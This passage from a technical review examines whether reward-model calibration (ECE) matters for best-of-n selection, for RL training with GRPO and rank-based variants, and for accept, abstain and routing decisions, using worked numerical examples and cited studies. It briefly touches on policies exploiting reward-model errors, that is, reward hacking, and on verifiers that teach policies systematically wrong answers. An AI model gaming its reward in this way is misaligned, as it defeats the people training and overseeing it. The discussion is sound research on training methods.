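To isolate the effect of calibration, one could change only the calibration of a single reward model, for example by dividing its scores by different temperatures. Dividing the scores would not change which answers best-of-n returns, but it could change the policy that reinforcement learning produces. The starting policy, prompts, training settings and random seeds should be the same for every version of the reward model. Larger scores also make the KL penalty relatively weaker, so one should compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy.

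For best-of-n, the open question is whether ECE helps a developer choose between reward models whose accuracy is already known. A researcher could test this by having all the reward models score the same answers from the same policy, measuring regret with one golden reward, and computing every ECE from the same pairs and bins. The researcher would then check whether ECE still predicts regret among models of equal accuracy.

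A raw correlation between calibration and quality can't show on its own whether ECE adds information beyond accuracy. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy correlates with best-of-16 quality at 0.87. If calibration correlated with accuracy at 0.8, it would correlate with quality at about 0.70 (0.8 × 0.87) even if it had no further connection with quality. Only a correlation clearly different from 0.70 would then show that ECE adds information. An 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.3 after accounting for accuracy would require about 86 reward models. This is feasible, since Malik and colleagues evaluated 113.

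## Does calibration matter when reward scores train a policy?

Halving all of a reward model's scores doesn't change any best-of-n choice. In reinforcement learning, it halves the raw update to the policy, because the score determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. Miscalibration can therefore harm training in ways that it can't harm best-of-n selection, although many training methods remove part of the miscalibration before updating the policy.

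### How a score becomes an update

Take one prompt and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number θ_i for each answer i. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities π_i. The average reward is J = Σ π_i r_i, and its slope with respect to θ_i is

∂J/∂θ_i = π_i × (r_i − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The four answers from the earlier example had proxy scores of 1.1, 1.6, 0.3 and −0.5. If each has a probability of 25%, the slopes are 0.12 for A, 0.24 for B, −0.08 for C and −0.28 for D. Training pushes B up twice as hard as A because B's score is twice as far above the average.

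In a real language model all answers share the same weights, and the rule becomes

∇J = average of r × ∇log π,

taken over the policy's own answers. Here ∇log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make an answer more likely. These directions average to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the policy can't make every answer more likely at once. Adding a constant to every score therefore doesn't change the average update.

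Multiplying every score on every prompt by the same constant also often matters little. Optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the constant mainly changes the balance between the reward and any KL penalty. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores still matter, both within a prompt and across prompts.

### The bias from a miscalibrated score

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, give the most explicit argument that training needs calibrated scores. They consider a verifier whose score r is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let f(r) be the share of correct answers among those with score r. The ideal update uses c in place of r, so the error in the average update is

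average of (r − c) × ∇log π = average of (r − f(r)) × ∇log π + average of (f(r) − c) × ∇log π.

The term containing r − f(r) is the calibration bias. It is zero when the verifier is calibrated, because r then equals f(r). If the ECE is computed without binning on the policy's own answers, the norm of this bias is at most the ECE times the maximum norm of ∇log π.

A calibrated verifier can still give a biased update, because the part with f(r) − c can remain. Shum and colleagues include only the calibration bias and conclude that the update is unbiased. Suppose the policy is right 60% of the time and the verifier gives every answer 0.6. The verifier is perfectly calibrated, but the average update is zero and the policy learns nothing. The remaining part disappears only if, among answers with the same score, correct and incorrect ones would move the weights in the same average direction. So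 an unbiased update also requires scores that separate right answers from wrong ones.

A high ECE doesn't guarantee a large bias in the average policy update. If every score is 0.2 too high, the ECE is 0.2, but the excess is the same for all answers and cancels out.

Miscalibration makes individual updates noisier when it exaggerates the differences between answers. The same appendix's claim that miscalibration always adds noise does not hold for a verifier whose scores are half the true probabilities, since its updates have a quarter of the variance of the calibrated ones.

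### What normalisation within a group removes

GRPO draws a group of answers to the same prompt and converts each score into an advantage, the number that replaces r in the update:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a short proof that replacing every score r with a × r + b, where a > 0, doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation is multiplied by a, so both constants cancel. For a preference model, this means that temperature scaling can remove most of the ECE without changing any GRPO updates.

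Other distortions remain. The table gives the advantages of the four answers for the golden reward, the original proxy scores and two altered versions of the scores.

| Answer | Golden reward | Proxy scores | Exponentials of the scores | B's score raised to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.56 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| C | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.68 | −0.56 |
| D | −1.30 | −1.41 | −1.12 | −0.93 |

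All three sets of proxy scores put the answers in the same order, so best-of-n would return B each time. But increasing B's score to 5 raises the group's mean above A's score, so training makes A less likely, although A is the best answer. *SetGRPO* (2026) describes this mechanism for rubric-based scores, where an error in one score changes the advantages of the whole group through the shared mean and scale.

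Verifiers are more exposed to this problem than preference models. A verifier's temperature is applied before the S-shaped function that produces the probability, so it changes the relative sizes of the gaps. If three answers have outputs of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, the lower gap is twice the upper one. A temperature of 2 turns the outputs into 0.50, 0.67 and 0.81, which makes the two gaps almost equal, and GRPO can't undo that change.

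Pass/fail verifiers are an exception because they give only two possible scores, so the shape of the scores can't be distorted. If the verifier accepts a share FP of wrong answers and rejects a share FN of correct ones, correct answers receive 1 − FN on average and wrong ones FP. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that subtracting the group mean removes FP and leaves a signal multiplied by J = 1 − FP − FN (this J is Youden's index, not the average reward). According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With FP = 0.2, FN = 0.1 and a policy that is right half of the time, the gap is 0.7/0.50, or about 1.4, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. Learning is slower but still favors correct answers when J is positive, stops when J is zero, and reverses when J is negative.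 These formulas assume random errors. A verifier that always accepts one kind of wrong answer would teach the policy to produce that kind of answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, since it gives every prompt the same weight, even those whose answers are all about equally good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus noise. If the noise has a variance of 0.04 and true quality has a variance of 1, noise makes up 4% of the variance in the normalised scores. If the variance of true quality is only 0.01, noise makes up 80%. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the division improved training when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference with exact 0/1 rewards in mathematics. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the normalised update is inversely proportional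 to the variance of the reward.

A calibrated preference model would give small margins to pairs on which annotators are nearly evenly split, so those prompts would get little weight. Group normalisation removes this information along with any errors in scale.

### Changing the shape on purpose

If the sizes of the gaps between scores are unreliable, training can ignore them. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ranks, from 2 for the best answer in the group to −2 for the worst. For the four answers, B gets 2, A 0.67, C −0.67 and D −2. Applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change these values, so calibration no longer affects training, just as it doesn't affect best-of-n.

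The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared the rank-based policies' answers with those of GRPO policies at the same training step. For the 8-billion-parameter model on summarisation, the rank-based policy won between 52% and 61% of comparisons at each of the 24 combinations of training step and sampling temperature. On general chat, it won more than half at 17 of the 24. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

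Part of this advantage may come from larger updates. With eight answers, the ranks have an average square of 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO's advantages, and Choi and colleagues link the faster progress to larger gradients and a quicker rise in KL divergence. A comparison at equal KL divergence would separate the effect of larger updates from the effect of using ranks. Still, training on order alone did at least as well in most comparisons, which suggests that training doesn't always need calibrated score sizes.

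*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the sizes of the score margins but compresses them. It subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies the S-shaped function to the difference, so the reward becomes the Bradley-Terry probability of beating the reference. A margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of 4 gives 0.98, so the policy gains little from raising an already high score. The calibration of the margins matters more with this method, because if the scores are twice as large as they should be, the reward flattens out at half the intended margin, and later normalisation within the group can't reverse this.

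A third approach is to model the uncertainty of each score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports better calibration, less exploitation of reward errors and better policies on three preference datasets. All three improved together, so the result can't show how much calibration contributed to the other two.

### Two verifiers with the same selection gain

Shum and colleagues came closest to comparing selection and training directly. They built verifiers that read the whole record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software issue and answer whether the attempt succeeded. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They tested the verifiers on 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and computed ECE with ten bins.

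Two early verifiers, A and B, raised the share of resolved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 points, respectively, when used to choose the top-scoring attempt. When their scores were used as training rewards, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

A's ECE was a third of B's, and Shum and colleagues consider calibration part of the explanation. But A's AUC was also 0.095 higher, so its scores separated successful attempts from failed ones better. B often gave low scores to successes and high scores to failures, which is an error in ranking as well as scale. The training data also differed. Each model had 20,000 examples, but A's came from several sources and policies, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from one source, with four failures for every success.

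The policy learned with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that also normalises scores within each group of attempts at the same task, so a uniform error in the level or scale of B's scores would have cancelled out. The collapse must therefore have come from scores in the wrong order, distorted gaps between scores, or both. A's higher AUC may overstate its advantage, because AUC also compares attempts at different tasks, which this training does not.

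A cleaner experiment would recalibrate B's scores with an increasing function, which preserves their order, and then train again. If training still collapsed, calibration wouldn't be the main problem. In their PPO experiments, Wen and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and the result, so the threefold difference in ECE isn't an obvious cause of the collapse.

A later training comparison used a poorly calibrated verifier that was neither A nor B. It had learned from only 5,000 examples, again from one source, with two failures for every success. According to the paper, its selection performance was comparable but its AUC and calibration were worse. The other runs used the final verifier, SWE-RM, which learned from about 100,000 examples, or unit tests, or both. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved after training:

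| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM and unit tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The policy trained with the poor verifier scored between 8 and 16 points lower than the one trained with SWE-RM alone. This is strong evidence that selection performance isn't a sufficient test for a training reward. It is weaker evidence about calibration, because a verifier trained on a twentieth of the data will have other faults. On SWE-bench Verified, adding SWE-RM's score to the unit-test reward raised the share of tasks solved in a single attempt from 51.8% to 54.8%.

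### The same verifiers in selection

The paper's other experiments, by contrast, show how calibration relates to selection for the same kind of verifier. In one, Shum and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. They used each resulting verifier to choose among 32 attempts by two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

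| Successes to failures | ECE: Flash | ECE: Max | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | Resolved: Flash | Resolved: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

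On Max, the ECE rises from 0.121 to 0.541 between the top and bottom rows, while the resolve rate falls by only 0.4 points. The best resolve rate, 71.8%, goes with an ECE of 0.299. The rank correlation between low ECE and a high resolve rate is 0.3 on Max and 0.7 on Flash, where the best- and worst-calibrated verifiers are also the best and worst selectors. AUC tracks selection more closely on both, with correlations of 0.8 on Max and 0.97 on Flash. These correlations come from only five verifiers, and a difference of 1.8 points in resolve rate is only nine tasks.

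The ECEs are probably high because the verifier's training data contain a much larger share of failures than Max produces. Max resolves 67% of the tasks in a single attempt, but only 11% of the attempts in the 1:8 training data succeed, so a verifier trained on this data will give scores that are too low. If this lowers the log-odds of every attempt by roughly the same amount, it raises ECE without changing the order of the attempts, which would explain why selection gets hardly any worse.

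The mismatch between ECE and resolve rate was even clearer when the source of the training data varied. On Flash, the verifier trained only on the SWE-smith dataset had the lowest ECE of the seven verifiers (0.033) and also the lowest resolve rate (58.4%). A verifier trained only on SWE-rebench had a higher ECE of 0.076 and a resolve rate of 61.2%.

Comparing the finished SWE-RM with earlier verifiers gives the opposite impression:

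| Verifier | Flash: AUC | Flash: ECE | Flash: resolved | Max: AUC | Max: ECE | Max: resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

Here ECE ranks the three verifiers correctly on both models, and AUC doesn't. But the verifiers also have different reading limits, which are 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for SWE-Gym, 76,000 for DeepSWE and 256,000 for SWE-RM. When Shum and colleagues restricted their own verifier to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and the resolve rate fell from 74.4% to 67.4%. The difference in reading limits could therefore account for most of the gap in selection.

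### A calibrated judge as the reward

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a paper from the company FuturixAI, comes closer to isolating the quality of the reward's probabilities. It compares two judges, built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, that assess whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. One takes its verdict from the model's ordinary next-token probabilities. The other, which FuturixAI developed, has an extra component trained to make decisions. Each judge sees the two options in both orders and averages the results, which reduces any preference for the option listed first.

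The researchers then calibrated both judges in the same way, using a two-parameter curve fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models to convert the judges' outputs into probabilities. They froze this curve and used each judge to train Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, for 100 steps. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the scores kept their own scale. During training, they also checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against the answer key, without using the key as a reward. This let them measure calibration on the policy's answers as they changed, which a fixed benchmark can't do.

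| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | AUC on the policy's answers | MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Baseline judge | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Decision judge | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The decision judge halved the ECE, and the policy trained with it scored 1.3 points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1. The researchers did one training run per reward, and two evaluations of the same saved policy differed by almost a point. They draw no conclusion about which judge trains the better policy. Both judges trained policies that clearly beat the one trained with the random reward.

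They attribute the small difference to the makeup of the groups. In 57% of them, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge could give much useful guidance. The decision judge's better ordering helped only in the remaining groups. When exactly one of the eight answers was correct, the decision judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the baseline judge.

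Some of the difference in ECE may also have had no effect on training. Both judges underestimated the policy's accuracy, the baseline judge by 0.09 to 0.13 on average and the decision judge by 0.04 to 0.06. Subtracting the group mean removes any part of this error that is the same for all answers in the group. The error would weaken the signal only if it lowered the scores of correct answers more than those of wrong ones, and ECE doesn't distinguish this from the shared error.

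Calibration also depended on the training problems. The researchers ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The decision judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The trained policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the answer key, and the difference was again not significant. The researchers blame overconfidence, citing average rewards of 0.41 for wrong answers and 0.73 for correct ones. However, this experiment also gave partial credit for correct steps before the first error, which supplied about half of the 0.41, by a rough calculation from the reported averages.

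### Accurate rewards that train slowly

The all-right and all-wrong groups are extreme cases of a reward model giving similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a policy improves when this happens, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They measure the spread of the scores with the reward variance, which is the average of (r − r̄)² over the policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two randomly drawn answers.

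In the simplified policy above, each slope is π_i × (r_i − r̄), so every slope is small when the variance is small. The gradient might in principle grow quickly once training starts, but Razin and colleagues proved that low variance prevents this too. For very small training steps and exact gradients, the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

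Dividing all scores by 1,000 divides the variance by a million and raises this lower limit on training time a hundredfold. The limit applies to gains in both the golden reward and the proxy reward.

Training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks all answers perfectly, if the model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. If a reward model orders almost every pair wrongly but scores one good answer much higher than the rest, the policy will quickly learn to write that answer. For best-of-n, by contrast, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. It ranks the candidates as the golden reward does, so the top-scoring candidate is the best one available, however small the differences in score.

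They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, with another reward model as the golden reward. Five trained proxies had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ordered 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. A sixth reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and training on it raised the golden reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on some proxies raised the golden reward more than training on the golden reward itself, but with longer training the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

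Across the six rewards, the gain in golden reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. With a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, the correlation was only 0.41 for variance alone but still 0.89 for the average.

How slowly the perfect reward trains a policy depends on the training method. Razin and colleagues made this reward by multiplying the golden reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They trained with RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would have almost entirely restored the shrunken scores. Dividing wouldn't have helped with a reward model that gives one unlikely answer an extreme score and all the others nearly the same score.

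The theory implies that, without group normalisation, a calibrated preference model changes the policy very little on prompts where the policy's answers are nearly equal in quality. Such a model gives a pair of answers a margin of 0.20 if annotators split 55 to 45 and 2.20 if they split 90 to 10, which makes the squared margin 120 times as large. Training less on the near-equal prompts is sensible if the small margins are right for each pair, but low ECE doesn't ensure that they are. A model that gives every answer the same score can have a low ECE and no reward variance.

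Overconfidence enlarges the margins between scores, but larger margins help only when they favour better answers. In another of Razin and colleagues' experiments, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest rise in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, the golden reward didn't rise correspondingly. Multiplying the scores of a low-variance model doesn't help much either. In Razin and colleagues' preliminary tests, this left the trends unchanged, and they point out that it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few answers.

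## What does calibration guarantee about decisions, and which uses of reward scores need it?

Calibration matters in decision theory because people who trust a calibrated forecast can't do better by reading it differently. Yet Wen and colleagues found almost no correlation between a reward model's ECE and regret. The two results are compatible because they compare the decision with different alternatives.

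### The guarantee

Suppose a forecast p gives the probability of an event, such as an answer being correct. A decision-maker chooses an action a and receives U(a, 1) if the event happens and U(a, 0) if it doesn't, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Trusting the forecast means choosing the action that would have the highest expected payoff if p were the true probability. Let f be the share of cases with forecast p in which the event happens. The exact calibration error is the average of |p − f|, with every distinct forecast kept separate instead of binned. The guarantee is

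payoff of the best rule that sees only the forecast − payoff from trusting the forecast ≤ 2 × exact calibration error.

The proof takes a few lines. If the event has probability x, the expected payoff of action a is

V_a(x) = x × U(a, 1) + (1 − x) × U(a, 0).

This is a straight line in x with a slope between −1 and 1, so replacing f with p changes the expected payoff of any action by at most |p − f|. Let a be the action that looks best at p, and b the action that is really best at f. Then

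V_b(f) ≤ V_b(p) + |p − f| ≤ V_a(p) + |p − f| ≤ V_a(f) + 2|p − f|.

The middle step holds because a is the best action at p. Trusting the forecast therefore lowers the payoff by at most 2|p − f| per case, and averaging over all forecasts gives the result. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proved this result with a factor of 4 for payoffs between −1 and 1. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) restates it with the factor of 2.

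The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose someone bets for or against an event and earns 1 for a correct bet. The forecast is 51%, but the event happens 41% of the time. Trusting the forecast earns 0.41 on average, which is 0.18 less than the 0.59 from betting the other way. The limit is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20.

The guarantee compares trusting the forecast with other rules that use only the forecast. Best-of-n regret sets a much harder standard, because it compares the chosen answer with the best one available. A reward model that gives every answer the same score implies a 50% probability for every pair. No rule that uses only this forecast can beat a coin toss, so none does better than trusting it. The model's expected regret in the four-answer example is still 0.35, because its scores don't distinguish better answers from worse ones and calibration can't supply that information.

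Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998, as Hu and Wu recount, that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Their forecaster chooses each forecast at random, with probabilities based on the past record, and its average calibration error shrinks towards zero even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

The payoff must also depend only on the action and the outcome. In the earlier example where a perfectly calibrated model did worse than a coin toss, the payoff also depended on the prompt, because mistakes lowered it more on hard prompts. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption about payoffs. For decision rules that use the input itself, it points to multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many groups of cases at once.

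### Why choosing between two answers is so forgiving

Picking one of two answers is a decision with a single threshold. If the right choice earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, someone who trusts the forecast p picks the first answer when p is above 0.5. When f is on the same side of 0.5 as p, trusting the forecast gives the best choice, so miscalibration doesn't reduce the expected payoff. When f is on the other side, miscalibration reduces it by 2|f − 0.5|.

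Hu and Wu give an example in which miscalibration does no harm to decisions. The forecast chance of rain is 40% on half of the days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% and 80% of those days, respectively, so the ECE is 0.20. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would take it on the same days if the forecasts were corrected.

The 100 invented pairs from earlier sections behave the same way. Because the model's higher-scoring answer was right in more than half of the pairs in each of the three groups (60%, 70% and 80%), miscalibration causes no loss in decision quality with either the original scores (ECE 0.060) or doubled scores (ECE 0.158). The guarantee only limits the loss to 0.12 and 0.316, respectively. The model still picks the worse answer in 33 pairs, but its confidence alone isn't enough to avoid those mistakes. Miscalibration would cause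 a loss only if the higher-scoring answers in some group were wrong more often than right.

This explains how ECE can fail to predict regret in selection without contradicting decision theory. Most of the error ECE measures in selection doesn't move a prediction across 0.5, and regret comes mostly from missing information, which ECE doesn't measure.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Many systems also have to decide whether the best answer they have is good enough to use. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs 4, and rejecting the answer earns 0. If an answer is correct with probability p, accepting it has an expected payoff of

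p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.9 to a group of answers of which only 60% are correct. The system accepts them for an expected return of 0.5 per answer, but the actual average return is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0. With a corrected score of 0.6, the system would have rejected them all, for a return of 0.

The same error does not affect which candidate is chosen. If a correction lowers 0.9 to 0.6 but keeps the scores in the same order, the same answer still ranks first, and only the decision to use it changes.

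Underconfidence also leads to worse decisions. The system rejects answers with a score of 0.7 even if they are correct 95% of the time, when accepting them would earn an average of 0.75 each.

If the loss from a wrong answer is c times the gain from a correct one, the threshold is c/(1 + c). This is 0.5 when c = 1, 0.8 when c = 4, and 0.95 when c = 19. As c rises, the decision depends more on the verifier's most confident scores, which are often the ones that overconfidence distorts most.

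A preference model can't make this decision from its raw scores, however well calibrated its margins are, because the scores have no fixed zero.

### Measuring calibration by its effect on decisions

The link between calibration and regret goes back to game theory. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) studies two players who play the same game repeatedly, each making calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and playing the best reply to the forecast. Their play approaches correlated equilibria, in which neither player could gain by replacing every use of one move with another. Swap regret is the gain someone could have made in hindsight by such replacements. Hu and Wu credit Foster and Vohra with the general result that forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has swap regret, whatever that person's payoffs.

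Later researchers asked how much calibration a particular set of decisions requires. Zhao and colleagues define decision calibration for predictions over several categories and a chosen set of loss functions. It requires that

average loss if outcomes followed the predictions = average loss that actually occurs

for every loss function in the set and every decision rule that is optimal for some loss function in the set. People whose loss function is in the set then know in advance how much they will lose on average. They also can't gain by borrowing a rule designed for another loss function in the set. The borrowed rule's actual loss equals its predicted loss, which is at least the predicted loss of their own best rule, and that equals the actual loss of their own rule.

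The number of examples needed for full calibration over C categories can grow exponentially with C. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for decisions among K actions, checking and achieving approximate decision calibration takes a number of examples that is only polynomial in K and C. Their algorithm searches for the decision rule that exposes the largest errors, shifts the predictions in each group that receives the same action by the group's average error, and repeats. They tested it on a classifier of seven kinds of skin lesion, using 500 random loss functions with three actions. The predicted losses moved closer to the actual losses, which fell slightly.

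A similar problem arises with reward models, because a forecast of which of 16 answers is best has 16 categories. But the algorithm's search step is hard, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) combines decision calibration with a second condition to limit regret against a set of benchmark policies.

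Kleinberg and colleagues consider a forecaster who doesn't know the users' payoffs. They define U-calibration error as the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have from trusting the forecasts, compared with always taking the single best action. Every such user therefore has low regret exactly when this error is small.

A good Brier score doesn't ensure this. Suppose an event happens half of the time, and a forecaster always predicts 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A user can bet on the event, winning 0.9 or losing 0.1, or bet against it, winning 0.1 or losing 0.9. Always betting on the event earns 0.4 per round on average, but following the forecasts earns only 0.3.

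U-calibration is easier to achieve than calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues give a sequential forecasting method whose total U-calibration error over T rounds grows only as √T, a rate that is impossible for ordinary calibration error. However, a forecaster can have no U-calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and a verifier gives 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. It ranks the answers perfectly, and trusting it is never worse than taking one fixed action. But with an acceptance threshold of 0.8, the system rejects every answer and earns nothing. A user who knew that every answer scored 0.75 was correct would accept those answers and earn 0.5 per answer overall.

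Hu and Wu's measure, the calibration decision loss (CDL), includes this kind of loss. It is the largest gain that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could get if each forecast were replaced with its observed frequency. They proved that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The gap between the two limits is wide. Always predicting 99% for an event that always happens gives an ECE of 0.01 and a CDL between 0.01 and 0.02. If 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 levels, each 0.01 too high, the ECE is again 0.01 but the CDL is at most 0.0008. An error affects a decision with one threshold only if it moves the forecast across that threshold, and here few forecasts are close enough to any given threshold for that to happen. Hu and Wu also proved that the worst decision between two actions accounts for at least half of the CDL, so checking every possible threshold approximates the CDL well.

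The 100 pairs show the same effect on a small scale. Suppose the system uses the higher-scoring answer only if its confidence is at least t, and otherwise abstains. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns 0. With t just below 0.80, the system should abstain on the 30 pairs with a confidence of 0.80, because only 70% of them are right, but it answers them anyway. It loses an average of 0.10 on each, or 0.03 averaged over all 100 pairs. With t just below 0.95, it makes the same mistake on the 20 most confident pairs and again loses 0.03 averaged over all pairs. No threshold leads to both errors, so the worst loss is half of the ECE.

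### Measuring the guarantee with real data

The exact calibration error in the guarantee is hard to measure. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that ECE is useful for decisions but often impossible to estimate from data. Reward margins rarely repeat exactly, so nearly every predicted probability comes with a single outcome, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency.

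Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues proved in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) that this problem is unavoidable for people who act on exact forecasts. In their example, forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and outcomes follow exactly those probabilities, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Because each forecast appears only once in a sample, a user whose loss is the squared error of each forecast could, in hindsight, have replaced every forecast with its outcome. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample.

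To solve this, they have the user round the forecasts before acting. The user's swap regret is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts. For T cases, the best number of bins is about the cube root of T. They also introduce a measure with soft bins that needs fewer cases for the same precision.

Rounding matters because binned ECE can be zero even when acting on the exact scores leads to bad decisions. Suppose half of the answers in a bin have a score of 0.78 and are always correct, while the other half have a score of 0.82 and are correct 60% of the time. The bin's average score and accuracy are both 0.80, so it adds nothing to the ECE. With the payoffs above, a user who acts on the exact scores rejects the first half, which would have earned 1.0 each, and accepts the second half, which loses an average of 1.0 each. A user who treats every answer in the bin as 0.80 breaks even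 on average.

Rossellini and colleagues propose the Cutoff Calibration Error, which measures calibration over intervals of forecasts. According to Bairaktari and colleagues, its guarantee covers only corrections that are increasing functions of the forecast. That restriction matters little for a reward model whose higher scores mean a higher chance that the response is right. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* proposes another measure, rankECE, which is meant to be measurable from samples and to give guarantees about decisions.

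Another approach adds random noise to the forecasts. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, 2025) shows that if forecasts lie within an average distance ε of perfectly calibrated ones, suitable noise reduces both their ECE and their CDL to the order of √ε. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) proves a related guarantee, also with noise. For reward models, a serious drawback is that noise can ruin the ranking. A verifier that gives 0.51 to correct answers and 0.49 to wrong ones ranks them perfectly, and noise would make its scores safer to trust partly by hiding which answers are correct.

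### Abstaining and sending prompts to a stronger model

Abstaining is the same decision as rejecting an answer, except that it may have a loss of its own. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0, and "I don't know" has a loss of β, the system should answer when its probability of being right is above 1 − β. Zhao and colleagues proved that confidence calibration, which ordinary ECE tests, is equivalent to decision calibration for exactly this family of losses. ECE therefore suits abstention much better than best-of-n.

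A routing system can use a verifier's score to decide whether to keep a cheaper model's answer or call a stronger model. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the stronger model is right 90% of the time but costs an extra 0.2 per prompt. Calling it is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, so the system should keep the cheaper model's answer if its probability of being correct is above 0.7. If the verifier gives a score of 0.9 to answers that are right only 60% of the time, the system keeps them and averages 0.6 per prompt instead of 0.7. If the stronger model's accuracy also varies between prompts, the system needs a calibrated forecast for that model too.

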